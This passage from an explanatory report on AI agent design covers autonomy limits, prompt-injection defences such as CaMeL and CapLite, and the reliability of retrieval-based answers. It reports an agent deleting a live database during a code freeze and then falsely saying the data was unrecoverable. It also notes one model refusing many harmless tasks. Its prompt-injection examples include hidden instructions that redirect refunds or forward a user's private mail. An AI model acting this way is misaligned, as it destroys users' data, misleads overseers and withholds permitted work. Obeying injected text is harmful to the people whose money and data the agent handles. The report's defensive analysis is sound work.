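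Wang and colleagues propose a way to decide how much work to give an agent. They measure a task's complexity by the number of distinct steps in it, and define an agent's autonomy as the highest complexity at which its success rate stays above a chosen threshold. Even in software engineering, where agents do best, success falls sharply as complexity rises. If the success rate on a task is below the threshold, say 80%, they recommend splitting the task into simpler parts. A language model can do the splitting, which keeps some structure without requiring a developer to write it in advance. They also found that agents are weak at retrieving information and coordinating with other people, and a refund agent has to do both.

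### Results from real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, unlike most jobs. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) presents results from the work of OpenAI's own researchers. TechRadar reports that agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These large gains in seven months support the claim that models are rapidly taking on longer work. Success also varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to only 25% for writing software to serve models to users.

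In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such data to dispute the forecasts. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend to the newest models gives task lengths 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

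METR measures a task's length by timing people who are new to it, which explains part of that gap. Naam notes that someone who knows the project could be up to ten times faster, but correcting fully for that would still leave a gap of three or four times. The comparison also relies on extrapolated horizons, and researchers may give their agents harder work as the agents improve, which would lower the success rate. Even so, these results are closer to ordinary use than a benchmark is, and given them, a horizon measured in hours is little reason for a shop to remove its checks.

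### Irreversible actions

Sutton's lesson is about how to get a task done well. It is no reason to let a system act irreversibly without a check, so people can accept it and still want a person to approve large payments. Even OpenAI, which sells general models, provides for such approvals. TechRadar reports that OpenAI still considers human researchers central to its work, and that its agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

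One of GPT-5's errors in the simulated shop shows why freedom to act should be considered separately. A customer asked for the best graphics card under $900 and added that the name on her account should be set to Sarah Kim. Ritchie and colleagues report that GPT-5 took this as an instruction to change the account name, when she was only identifying herself. A shop can easily reverse a name change, unlike a payment to the wrong person, which it may never recover.

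How much this concession matters depends on the work. A research assistant that only reads documents can choose its own steps with little risk of irreversible harm, so requiring approval for consequential actions would rarely interrupt it. At a refund desk, most useful actions move money or promise something to a customer. A general model could investigate each case freely there, but it would still have to wait for approval before many of the actions customers want.

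## The case for free choice inside limits enforced by software

A third group cares less about how the model works than about what it can do. They would let it investigate a refund in any order, but have the payment software reject any refund above, say, $100 without a supervisor's approval, regardless of what the model writes. OWASP (2026), an open community that publishes guidance on software security, supported this approach when announcing its latest list of risks for language model applications. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, said security must evolve by "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around what a system can access, decide and do.

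People who take this view agree with supporters of general models that developers often cannot foresee the best steps, and with advocates of tight restriction that a model's own judgement is not enough to protect other people's money. They don't want a person to approve every action, partly because tired reviewers let unsafe ones through. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) say in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that forbidden actions on a company's agent platform should be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". One of their examples is a card-fraud system that approves or declines each payment within milliseconds. Nobody could review each decision, but the system can act only within rules that people set beforehand.

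### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 an AI agent made by Replit, which sells tools for building software, deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, a software investor and the founder of SaaStr. Lemkin had spent nine days building an app with the agent and had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports the loss of 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. By that account, the agent ran destructive commands after some of its database queries came back empty, then falsely claimed that the data could not be recovered.

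Lemkin recovered the data, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demonstration, although it held real data, and that he lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the live app, so an agent that could change test data could also delete live data without getting past any safeguard. The code freeze existed only as text in a conversation. A model will usually follow such text, but the deletion went through because the freeze had not changed the database's permissions.

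Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its tools for undoing changes, and add a planning mode in which users could discuss a project with the agent without risking their code. According to *Development and production* in Replit's current documentation, a published app uses the live database while the editor keeps using the development one. The agent can still make a destructive mistake during development, but the separation means it will normally destroy only test data, even if it follows instructions no better than before.

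### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

Security specialists call the underlying weakness excessive agency. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damage, whatever made the model go wrong, so the term covers both mistakes and attacks. OWASP divides the causes into excessive functionality, where the agent has tools it does not need; excessive permissions, where a tool has more access to other systems than the job requires; and excessive autonomy, where a high-impact action goes ahead without independent approval.

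OWASP illustrates all three with an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. The developer gives it an extension that can send messages as well as read them. An attacker then emails the user a message that tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. An extension that can only read mail would prevent this by removing the unneeded function. A read-only login would remove permission to send, and requiring the user to press "send" on every message would remove the autonomy.

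Any one of these would stop the theft, but only the last depends on the user's attention. A developer should use the others wherever the job allows. A refund agent has to be able to pay refunds, so the shop cannot remove that function, but it can limit whom the agent pays and how much.

By OWASP's categories, the Replit agent had excessive permissions, because a development session could write to live data, and excessive autonomy, because it could delete that data without confirmation. OWASP recommends that the system receiving requests decide whether to allow each one. At the shop, the order system would check that an order belongs to the logged-in customer, instead of relying on the model to check.

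### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of doing its job. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and its data as text and cannot reliably separate them. The attacker can be the user or somebody who controls an email, web page or document that the agent reads. At the shop, for example, a seller could hide an instruction in a product description that the refund agent later reads while checking an order. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is first on OWASP's 2026 list and excessive agency is third.

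In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection while both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. They propose assuming that an attack will sometimes fool the model, and designing the rest of the system so that untrusted text cannot trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it.

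### What each layer can guarantee

Written instructions can cover matters that permissions cannot, such as tone, but they guarantee nothing. Models differ widely in how well they resist attacks without outside protection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a version of AgentDojo, which tests agents on office, messaging, banking and travel tasks while some of the data they read contains an attacker's instructions. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and in none of 949 against GPT-5.5.

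These results may be a sign that the problem is shrinking, but the test uses a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in large-scale testing, attacks that adapt to the model have broken every frontier model covered. Fable 5 also refused many harmless tasks in the fixed-attack test, so general caution may explain part of its low figure. Better resistance to attackers would not have helped Lemkin, since nobody attacked the Replit agent.

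Input and output classifiers check text for attacks, forbidden content or requests outside the agent's task. They can do very well on a fixed test such as AgentDojo, where *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that a filter running on GPT-4.1 cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 54.5% to zero. Classifiers can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that another detector cut the share completed under attack from 61% to 32%. Some of those tasks were impossible with or without the detector because the attacker's text had overwritten information the agent needed, such as the contents of a bill, so this flaw does not explain the drop.

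Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that a classifier makes an attack harder, because the attacker must fool both the agent and the classifier, but they object that it cannot rule an attack out. For example, a furniture shop might use a classifier to reject messages that are not about furniture. If a customer put a question about a sofa and an unrelated request into one message, the classifier might let both through, because it classifies the message as a whole.

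A fixed output format can guarantee the form of a model's answer, though not its accuracy, because ordinary code enforces it. For example, if the software accepts only "yes" or "no" when a model is asked whether a document is an invoice, a malicious document cannot pass an instruction to the next stage. It can still make the model answer "yes" when the document is not an invoice.

An agent can call only the tools on its permitted list. If the refund agent has no tool for changing prices, it cannot change a price. The guarantee is much weaker if one of the tools is open-ended. If an agent only needs to write files, OWASP advises giving it a tool that does only that, rather than one that can run any command on a computer. Narrow tools can also be dangerous in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even if an assistant can only find and move files, an attacker might get it to move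 sensitive files to a public drive.

Credentials limit what each permitted tool can access. OWASP and one of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed favour giving a tool only the rights of the user it acts for, rather than a shared account that can open everybody's files. But credentials do not control what the agent says about the records it is allowed to read.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent's code can run with only the connections it needs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend one for an agent that writes code to analyse a company's databases, and judge that it would not make the agent less useful. The sandbox can keep harmful code away from live systems and stop it from sending data to an outside server, but confidential information may still leak through the charts and answers the agent returns to its user. Sandboxes also depend on people configuring them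 correctly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that agents in misconfigured security tests had reached the systems of real organisations that year.

Spending limits reduce the size of a loss but don't prevent it. If the payment software allows at most $100 per refund and 20 refunds a day, a fooled agent can cost the shop at most $2,000 a day. A limit per refund alone would give much weaker protection, because an attacker could split a large sum into many small refunds. OWASP says that limits on how often an agent may act also reduce damage without preventing it, by giving staff more time to notice a problem.

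Making actions reversible helps after a mistake, but only if the system saves everything the agent changed. *StateFork* (2026), by the Columbia University research group DAPLab, points out that after a few steps an agent's changes can extend beyond database tables into the wider computing environment. Restoring the database alone would leave the other changes in place, so DAPLab has released tools that save and restore the whole environment. Replit warns users that rolling back a project does not change its database by default, and that they must restore the live database separately. Rollback also cannot undo effects outside the system, such as an email a customer has read or a payment the recipient has already spent.

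### Six designs that limit what an attacker's text can do

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to combine such limits against prompt injection. Each one gives up some of the agent's freedom.

| Design | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches each request to a prepared action and never sees the result | It cannot handle a request that nobody prepared for, or respond to what an action returns |
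| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | It cannot add a step after finding something unexpected |
| Map-reduce | Separate models without dangerous tools each read one document and return a restricted answer, which software or another model combines | It suits only tasks that split into independent pieces |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing untrusted text, while another reads that text but has no tools | The planning model cannot adjust its plan to what the text contains |
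| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives, and software runs it | The program must anticipate every case it will need to handle |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's message into a query, then deletes the message before the model writes its reply | The reply cannot use any detail that the query left out |

The designs also differ in what an attacker can do. Suppose an assistant has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot make it email anyone else but can change what the email says. Under map-reduce, a malicious file can at worst make the system mishandle that file.

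Context minimisation protects against attacks by the user. If a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount, the system turns the request into a database search and deletes the message, so the model that writes the quote sees only the search results. This would suit many questions at a refund desk, but the model would not see the explanation from the customer who had been in hospital unless the query had a field for it.

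Most of these designs make the third view harder to hold in its simplest form. If untrusted text must not influence an agent's actions, the agent cannot be entirely free to choose its next step after reading that text. The model may still write a different plan for each request, which gives it more freedom than a fixed workflow, but it must decide much of the plan early. In the test by Ritchie and colleagues, for example, a plan with a single search would have missed the "Vortex Labs" graphics cards that Claude found.

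A compromise is to restrict only the actions that change something. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) describes a system in which the model commits to its write actions, such as sending a message or making a payment, before it reads any tool result. It can then search freely, adapting each search to what it has found. An attacker's text in those results may slow the model down or distort its answer, but cannot add a payment.

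### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is the best-known attempt to turn these ideas into a working system. It combines the dual LLM design with the code-then-execute design. Suppose a shop employee asks an agent to refund order 417 to the original payment method and email the customer a confirmation. The customer's note on the order contains a hidden instruction to pay a different account.

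A privileged model receives the employee's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the order or the note. It writes a short Python program that fetches the order, takes the payment method from it, issues the refund and sends the email. Because the model writes the program before any outside data arrives, the hidden instruction cannot add a second payment.

Software called an interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools. If the program needs information from free text, such as which item the customer returned, it calls a quarantined model, which reads the note but has no tools. The interpreter stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable that the program can use but the privileged model never sees.

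Hidden text can still change the quarantined model's answers, so CaMeL also controls where those answers may go. The interpreter records the source of every value and which other values it depends on. Before each tool call, it checks the inputs against a security policy. If the privileged model had written a worse program that took the payment account from the note instead of the order, the hidden text could supply the attacker's account. A policy that accepts only accounts from the order record would still block the refund, because the interpreter has recorded that this account came from the note.

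The policy is therefore as important as the split between the two models, because it protects the data that goes into the actions, while the split protects the choice of actions. Peters-Gill and colleagues give the example of a rule that stops an agent from emailing private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's prepared branches runs. If the program says to pay a late refund whenever the note mentions a hospital stay, a customer can get the refund by lying about a stay. CaMeL would still be working as designed, because the program already contained that payment.

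CaMeL also trusts the user's request, which is reasonable for an employee's assistant because the employee has little reason to attack it. At a public refund desk, the user is a customer who may well want a refund the shop does not owe. CaMeL would stop a third party from hijacking the customer's session, but the shop would still need its order system and payment software to enforce its rules against the customer.

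### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* introduced CaMeL and tested it on AgentDojo. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks, with comparable performance on the tasks. Later tests confirmed the security result but showed a much larger drop in task performance.

Xu and colleagues tested CaMeL and several other defences against the same 13,935 attacks on 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on modest hardware. Besides CaMeL, the table includes Progent, in which the model writes a list of permissions for each request and software enforces them, and CapLite, the researchers' own design. Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, are a rough measure of running cost.

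| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL blocked more than 99% of the attacks that succeeded against unprotected agents, but it completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks and used over three times as many tokens. Much of the drop in completed tasks came from models failing to write a working program, which Granite-4.2-8B did in 68% of runs. An agent that does nothing is also very hard to attack, so part of CaMeL's security on the weakest models comes from these failures.

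CaMeL reduces task success less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks that an agent delegates to four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate of five models by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. If this trend continues, CaMeL will become more practical as models get better at planning and writing code. But the loss was still large for the two strongest models. No attack succeeded on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the case for using CaMeL with that model rests on attacks that the test did not include.

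Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off CaMeL's security policies, to avoid choosing rules arbitrarily. Their figures therefore measure only what is lost by fixing the program before the data arrives. A shop that added rules about payment accounts would get more protection but would probably block some more work.

*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only add a prompt or a filter, because it has to generate a program that is typically longer than an ordinary tool call.

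The protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built systems in which one agent gives instructions to others and each runs CaMeL separately. On their version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average rate of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every remaining success, one agent had included untrusted data in its instructions to another, and the second agent treated that data as trusted. The researchers then made agents send instructions and data through separate channels. No attack succeeded after that, but the change reduced usefulness on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average.

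### Who writes the policy

A software limit works only as well as the rule someone writes for it. A rule that is too loose allows harm, and one that is too strict blocks useful work. People who prefer general models can argue that writing good rules for every possible task is as hopeless as writing good steps for each one.

Having the model write the rules does not solve this. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Progent's model-written permissions let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models and also blocked ordinary work. Larger models did not write safer permissions. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, partly because the larger models followed the attackers' instructions more often.

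CapLite takes its rules from the tools' descriptions. Fixed code sorts the tools into those that read and those that write, and identifies the inputs that determine whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient or an amount. A write goes ahead only if the user's request states each of those values exactly. For example, if an employee asked the agent to refund $40 on order 417, the refund would go ahead. If she asked it to refund whoever complained yesterday, the agent would find the order number only in its search results, so it would have to ask her to confirm it.

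Nobody answered such questions in the test, so CapLite's score is lower than it would be in practice. But these questions account for only 8–12% of its failures. Even if all those tasks had succeeded after a confirmation, CapLite would have completed at most about 37% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% for an agent with no defence. Most of its failures happened because small models planned poorly, often leaving out an action the task needed. The gap between CapLite and an agent with no defence might be much smaller with the strongest models, but Xu and colleagues did not test CapLite on them.

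All these results come from agents that handle a broad mix of office, banking and travel tasks. Limits are much easier to write for a shop's refund agent, because the shop has already decided that returns close after 30 days and that money goes back to the original payment method, and a programmer can put both rules into one refund tool. The objection is therefore strongest against general agents whose future tasks nobody can list. This weakens the third view as an alternative to narrow tasks, since the limits are easiest to write when the task is narrow.

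The rules also need maintenance. Hsu and colleagues warn that an agent's limits can disappear unintentionally when staff add tools, change credentials or update the model. They want a company to state what each agent may do in a form that testers can try to disprove. For example, a claim that the refund agent cannot pay more than $100 would fail if a tester found one way to get a larger payment, or if the limit appeared in the company's documents but not in the running software.

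### Harm that the rules allow

Permissions cannot stop an agent from being wrong. The refund agent breaks no access rule if it misreads a delivery date and refuses a valid return, or if it wrongly tells a customer that the shop accepts returns for 60 days. CapLite has this limitation too, because it checks a message's recipient but not its text, which the model writes.

Some harmful actions are of the same kind as the agent's ordinary work. A $90 refund to a customer who never returned the goods is within a $100 limit and goes to the right account. The shop could make the refund tool wait until the warehouse has scanned the parcel, which would replace one more judgement with a rule that software can enforce. It could not write such a rule for the customer who had been in hospital, because no database records whether her excuse is good enough.

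Hsu and colleagues would have a company certify that its platform keeps the agents built on it within set limits, but they say the certificate is no evidence of whether any agent's work is good. A shop that has secured its payments must still check whether its agent gives customers the right return period, which depends on what the agent reads and how well it uses that information.

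## Does a fixed knowledge base make answers more reliable?

A shop usually puts its return period and other rules in a knowledge base, which the agent searches before it answers. Searching it prevents many errors about facts the model never learned, but helps much less with common knowledge. The agent can still answer wrongly when the knowledge base contains the right document.

### From a document to an answer

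Suppose a customer asks whether she can return opened headphones. The shop's policy allows returns within 30 days, but a later paragraph excludes opened headphones unless they are faulty. An agent using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers in several steps, and an error at any of them can produce the wrong reply.

The collection must first contain the right documents. If it lacks a policy or holds only last year's version, no later step can recover the current rule.

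Software then divides each document into passages, often called chunks. If it cuts between the 30-day rule and the exception, the passage with the rule seems to allow the return. In *DCD*, a design from the company red mad robot, neighbouring passages overlap by 5–10% of their length (Kovalskii, Belov and colleagues, 2026). The overlap keeps a sentence at the boundary whole, but it doesn't keep a rule together with an exception two pages later.

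Next, software indexes the passages for search. A keyword index records which words each passage contains. An embedding index turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If the shop edits its policy but nobody updates the index, the agent keeps finding the old text.

When the question arrives, software searches the index for matching passages. A keyword search for "headset" can miss a policy that uses the word "headphones". An embedding search handles synonyms better, but might return the warranty terms for earphones, which are close in meaning but don't answer the question. In the design by Kovalskii and colleagues, a model chooses a subject area, then a collection, then a document before the detailed search begins. This excludes irrelevant passages, but if the model classifies the question under repairs, the search never reaches the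 returns policy.

The software ranks the results and keeps the top few, sometimes after a second model has reordered them by relevance. It can therefore discard the passage needed to answer the question. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested models on questions about the video game Minecraft, using a search that kept five passages from the game's wiki. For 9% of the answerable questions, those five did not include the passage the question was based on.

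The software then gives the model the question and the passages, and the model writes an answer. The model can misread a correct passage or rely on an irrelevant one. Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, found that a small model sometimes took a value from the wrong row or column of a table, or pursued a side topic in a document that contained the answer. The model can also add something that no passage supports, such as a promise that the shop will pay the return postage.

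Many systems attach a citation to each claim, but a real, relevant citation can still fail to support the claim. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a person who has lost a US federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. An answer could wrongly say yes and cite the rule that sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, though the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer would still pass a check that the citation exists and concerns appeal deadlines.

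Finally, some systems check the answer against the passages before the customer sees it. Another model usually does the checking, and it can also be wrong. One check in the design by Kovalskii and colleagues saves time by examining only the first 150 tokens, so it would miss an invented promise at the end of a long answer.

### Answers that are faithful but false

Suppose a shop has cut its return period from 60 days to 30 but left the old page in its agent's knowledge base. The agent finds the old page, tells a customer that she has 60 days, and cites the page correctly. A checker that compares answers with source passages would approve this false answer because the page supports it. If the agent had ignored the page and guessed 30 days, the checker would have rejected the correct answer as unsupported.

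If the agent misreads a correct page, the shop can change the model, the search or the checks. If the page itself is wrong, someone has to fix it, because a better model will repeat the mistake more consistently.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests whether small models can detect a wrong source. The researchers replaced the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, then mixed that passage with four others that contained no answer. The model was supposed to abstain, but instructions to do so failed. Some of the methods also had the model answer without any passages, so that software could compare the two answers. This comparison could expose a wrong date for a famous battle, which the model may have learned in training, but not a wrong return period for a shop whose rules it never learned.

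### What a collection adds to memory

Retrieval can greatly reduce wrong answers when the information needed is in the collection but not in the model's memory. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three commercial RAG services with a model that had no documents. Wrong answers fell from about 56% without documents to 2–3% with retrieval. Do Rosario founded CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three services, but OpenAI's service scored best. Most of the questions had answers in the collection, which favours retrieval, but most questions at a refund desk can also be answered from its documents.

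Haque and colleagues tested how the benefit varies with the kind of question. Their system first answers from memory, splits the answer into separate claims, and scores its confidence in them. If the score is high enough, it returns the answer without searching. Otherwise it identifies the subject, searches trusted sources for that subject, and turns to the open web only if those sources fail. It discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer, and checks each claim against the remaining documents. If neither search supports an answer, it returns an apology.

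Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, generated all the answers. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, compared each answer with the one Llama gave from memory alone, and either chose the better answer or rated them as tied.

| Questions | System preferred | Tie | Memory preferred | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held a role between two dates (TimeQA) | 72 | 10 | 4 | 83.7% |
| Exact world statistics (MMLU Global Facts) | 39 | 8 | 3 | 78.0% |
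| Current events and false premises (FreshQA) | 97 | 37 | 16 | 64.7% |
| Popular myths (TruthfulQA) | 82 | 56 | 12 | 54.7% |
| General knowledge (HaluEval) | 75 | 45 | 30 | 50.0% |

On general knowledge questions, the judge preferred the system's answers in 50% of cases and answers from memory in only 20%, which suggests that searching made some difference. Without the ties, the system won 71% of the general questions and 95% of the dated ones, a smaller gap than in the headline figures. Answering from memory worked well on common knowledge, and the system itself answered 20% of the general questions without searching.

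These results are weak evidence about closed collections in particular. The system could use the open web, and it also filtered documents and checked claims, while the memory-only model had one attempt and no checks, so any or all of these differences could have produced the gain. The judge was also a model, and its preferences don't measure accuracy. In about 12 of the losses, it seems to have preferred a plain denial to a long, hedged one. The search service's quota ran out during the dated questions, so the 83.7% comes from 86 questions instead of the planned 150. A small model also retains fewer facts than a frontier model, so it has more to gain from searching.

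Medical tests support the point about memory. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) tested the same models with and without medical document collections and found that retrieval brought small, inconsistent gains on open questions. On multiple-choice questions, it often made the smaller models less accurate, and choosing a better model helped more than adding a collection. Qwen2.5-72B scored 85.6% without documents, more than two points above the best result of any 7-billion-parameter model with them.

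The same collection can also help one model and make its successor less accurate. *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment* (2025) found that Llama 2 answered more questions correctly with retrieved documents than without them, while Llama 3 did better without them. Both models are old, but the result fits the argument that hand-built support becomes less useful as models improve.

### The errors that remain in legal answers

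*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) looks most closely at the errors that remain with a fixed collection. It examines answers to 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. The answers came from eight systems, each pairing one of four models with either BM25, a standard keyword search, or E5, an embedding search.

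They divided each answer into claims, the smallest statements that someone can verify separately. A claim counted as a hallucination if the evidence contradicted or did not support it. The table shows the share of answers with at least one hallucination, and the average share of an answer's claims that were hallucinations.

| System | GDPR answers | GDPR claims | Civil code answers | Civil code claims |
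|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 4.6% | 45.8% | 17.9% |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 3.4% | 41.1% | 16.4% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 2.9% | 15.5% | 4.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 1.5% | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 9.5% | 32.1% | 11.2% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% | 4.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 5.6% | 22.0% | 4.9% |

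Das and colleagues rate BM25 with GPT-5 as the best system. On the GDPR, it tied with two others for the lowest share of faulty answers and had the lowest share of faulty claims. Its share of faulty answers was much higher than its share of faulty claims because its GDPR answers averaged about 18 claims each. If each of 18 claims independently had a 1.5% chance of being faulty, about 24% of answers would contain at least one faulty claim. A shorter answer gives the model fewer chances to add something unsupported. The worst system for both laws used Llama, and nearly half of its answers contained a fault.

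For each law, all eight systems searched the same collection, so the collection cannot explain the differences between them. Much of the difference came from the model. Averaged over both search methods and both laws, Llama produced faulty answers 39% of the time, Mixtral 24%, GPT-5 22% and GPT-4 19%. The two search methods had similar average rates, 26% for BM25 and 25% for E5, but switching methods had large and opposite effects on some models. On the civil code, switching from BM25 to E5 cut Mixtral's rate from 41.1% to 13.7% and raised GPT-5's from 8.3% to 22.0%. A shop therefore has to test its search method and model together.

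GPT-5's advantage did not extend to 142 further questions written by a legal expert. Between 18% and 34% of its answers contained a fault, depending on the law and the search method, compared with 4% to 18% for GPT-4. When only claims that contradicted the evidence counted as faults, GPT-5 did as well as GPT-4 or better. It seems to have added more unsupported material but made fewer outright errors.

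The lowest error rates may also be underestimates. Das and colleagues report both a broad rate and a strict rate that counts only contradicted claims. By their definitions, the broad rate includes those claims, so the strict rate should never exceed it. Yet for BM25 with GPT-5, the best system on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6% and the broad rate is 8.3%. They do not explain the discrepancy, so the system's error rate may be closer to one answer in six than one in twelve.

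The researchers did not run any model without the collection, so their results show how many errors remain but not how many the collection prevented. They also used older models and did not vary the prompts, and tests of commercial legal products raise further questions. Still, the results show that a fixed collection does not guarantee a supported answer.

Some of the hardest questions contained a false premise. One was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not. Many systems answered as if the premise were true. A law rarely lists the rules it does not contain, so the model has to detect that nothing it has read supports the premise.

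### Why passages can discourage abstention

Retrieval gives a model material for an answer even when the retrieved passages don't contain the correct one. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a mostly Google study presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, separated two causes of error. The passages may lack the answer, or the model may fail to use an answer that is there.

They define a question as having sufficient context if the passages allow a plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Paris could be in France or Texas. If the passage adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context is sufficient. The definition does not require the passages to be true, so the shop's outdated policy would be sufficient context for the wrong return period. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the definition to 115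 difficult examples that people had labelled, with 93% accuracy.

Joren and colleagues found that models declined to answer less often when given retrieved documents. The share of questions declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that any added text makes a model more confident, whether or not the text contains the answer.

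Part of this fall is desirable, because the passages did answer some of the questions. Better evidence of a problem is that models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the passages were insufficient. But they were also right 35–62% of the time in these cases, often from memory or a lucky guess, so requiring them to always abstain would have removed many correct answers.

The Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues isolates the problem better. They wrote 300 questions about features that were added to the game's wiki after the collection's cut-off date, and checked whether models might have learned the answers in training. The right response to all 300 was to admit that the information was missing. They also asked 700 questions that the collection could answer. They tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some models both with and without extended reasoning.

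| Set-up | Admitted the gap | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

A single search made models much more likely to report that they lacked information, apparently the opposite of what Joren and colleagues found. The two studies measured different things, since Joren and colleagues counted abstentions on all questions, including those that retrieval had made answerable. The studies also used different models and prompts.

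Results from repeated searches support the explanation that extra text makes a model overconfident. Letting models search again reduced how often they admitted not knowing by ten points and raised accuracy by less than one point. Giving them ten passages instead of five also made these admissions less frequent. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching again it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The test cannot separate the effect of extra searches from that of extra text, and it used a game's wiki, which may not resemble a shop's policies.

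A model can also treat something missing from its sources as if it did not exist. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that it was not a recognised item and therefore gave none. The armour existed but was newer than the collection. Similarly, an agent at the shop might tell a customer that her headphones do not exist if nobody has added the new model to the catalogue.

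Larger models answered more questions correctly in this test, but neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at admitting gaps. Twenty of the 27 models had open weights, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest closed models. Still, it is a reason not to expect the next upgrade to solve the problem.

### How to make an agent admit a gap

One approach is to change what the search tool returns. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested this on questions whose answers were missing from the collection. Averaged over Anthropic's Haiku and the small model Qwen3-8B, agents abstained 79.4% of the time when the tool returned an empty list. A short explanation that the sources lacked an answer raised this to 83.7%, and a direct instruction to abstain raised it to 92.5%. When the tool returned the weak passages with a mild warning, agents abstained only 29.2% of the time.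 The software should therefore withhold such passages, though it must first recognise them.

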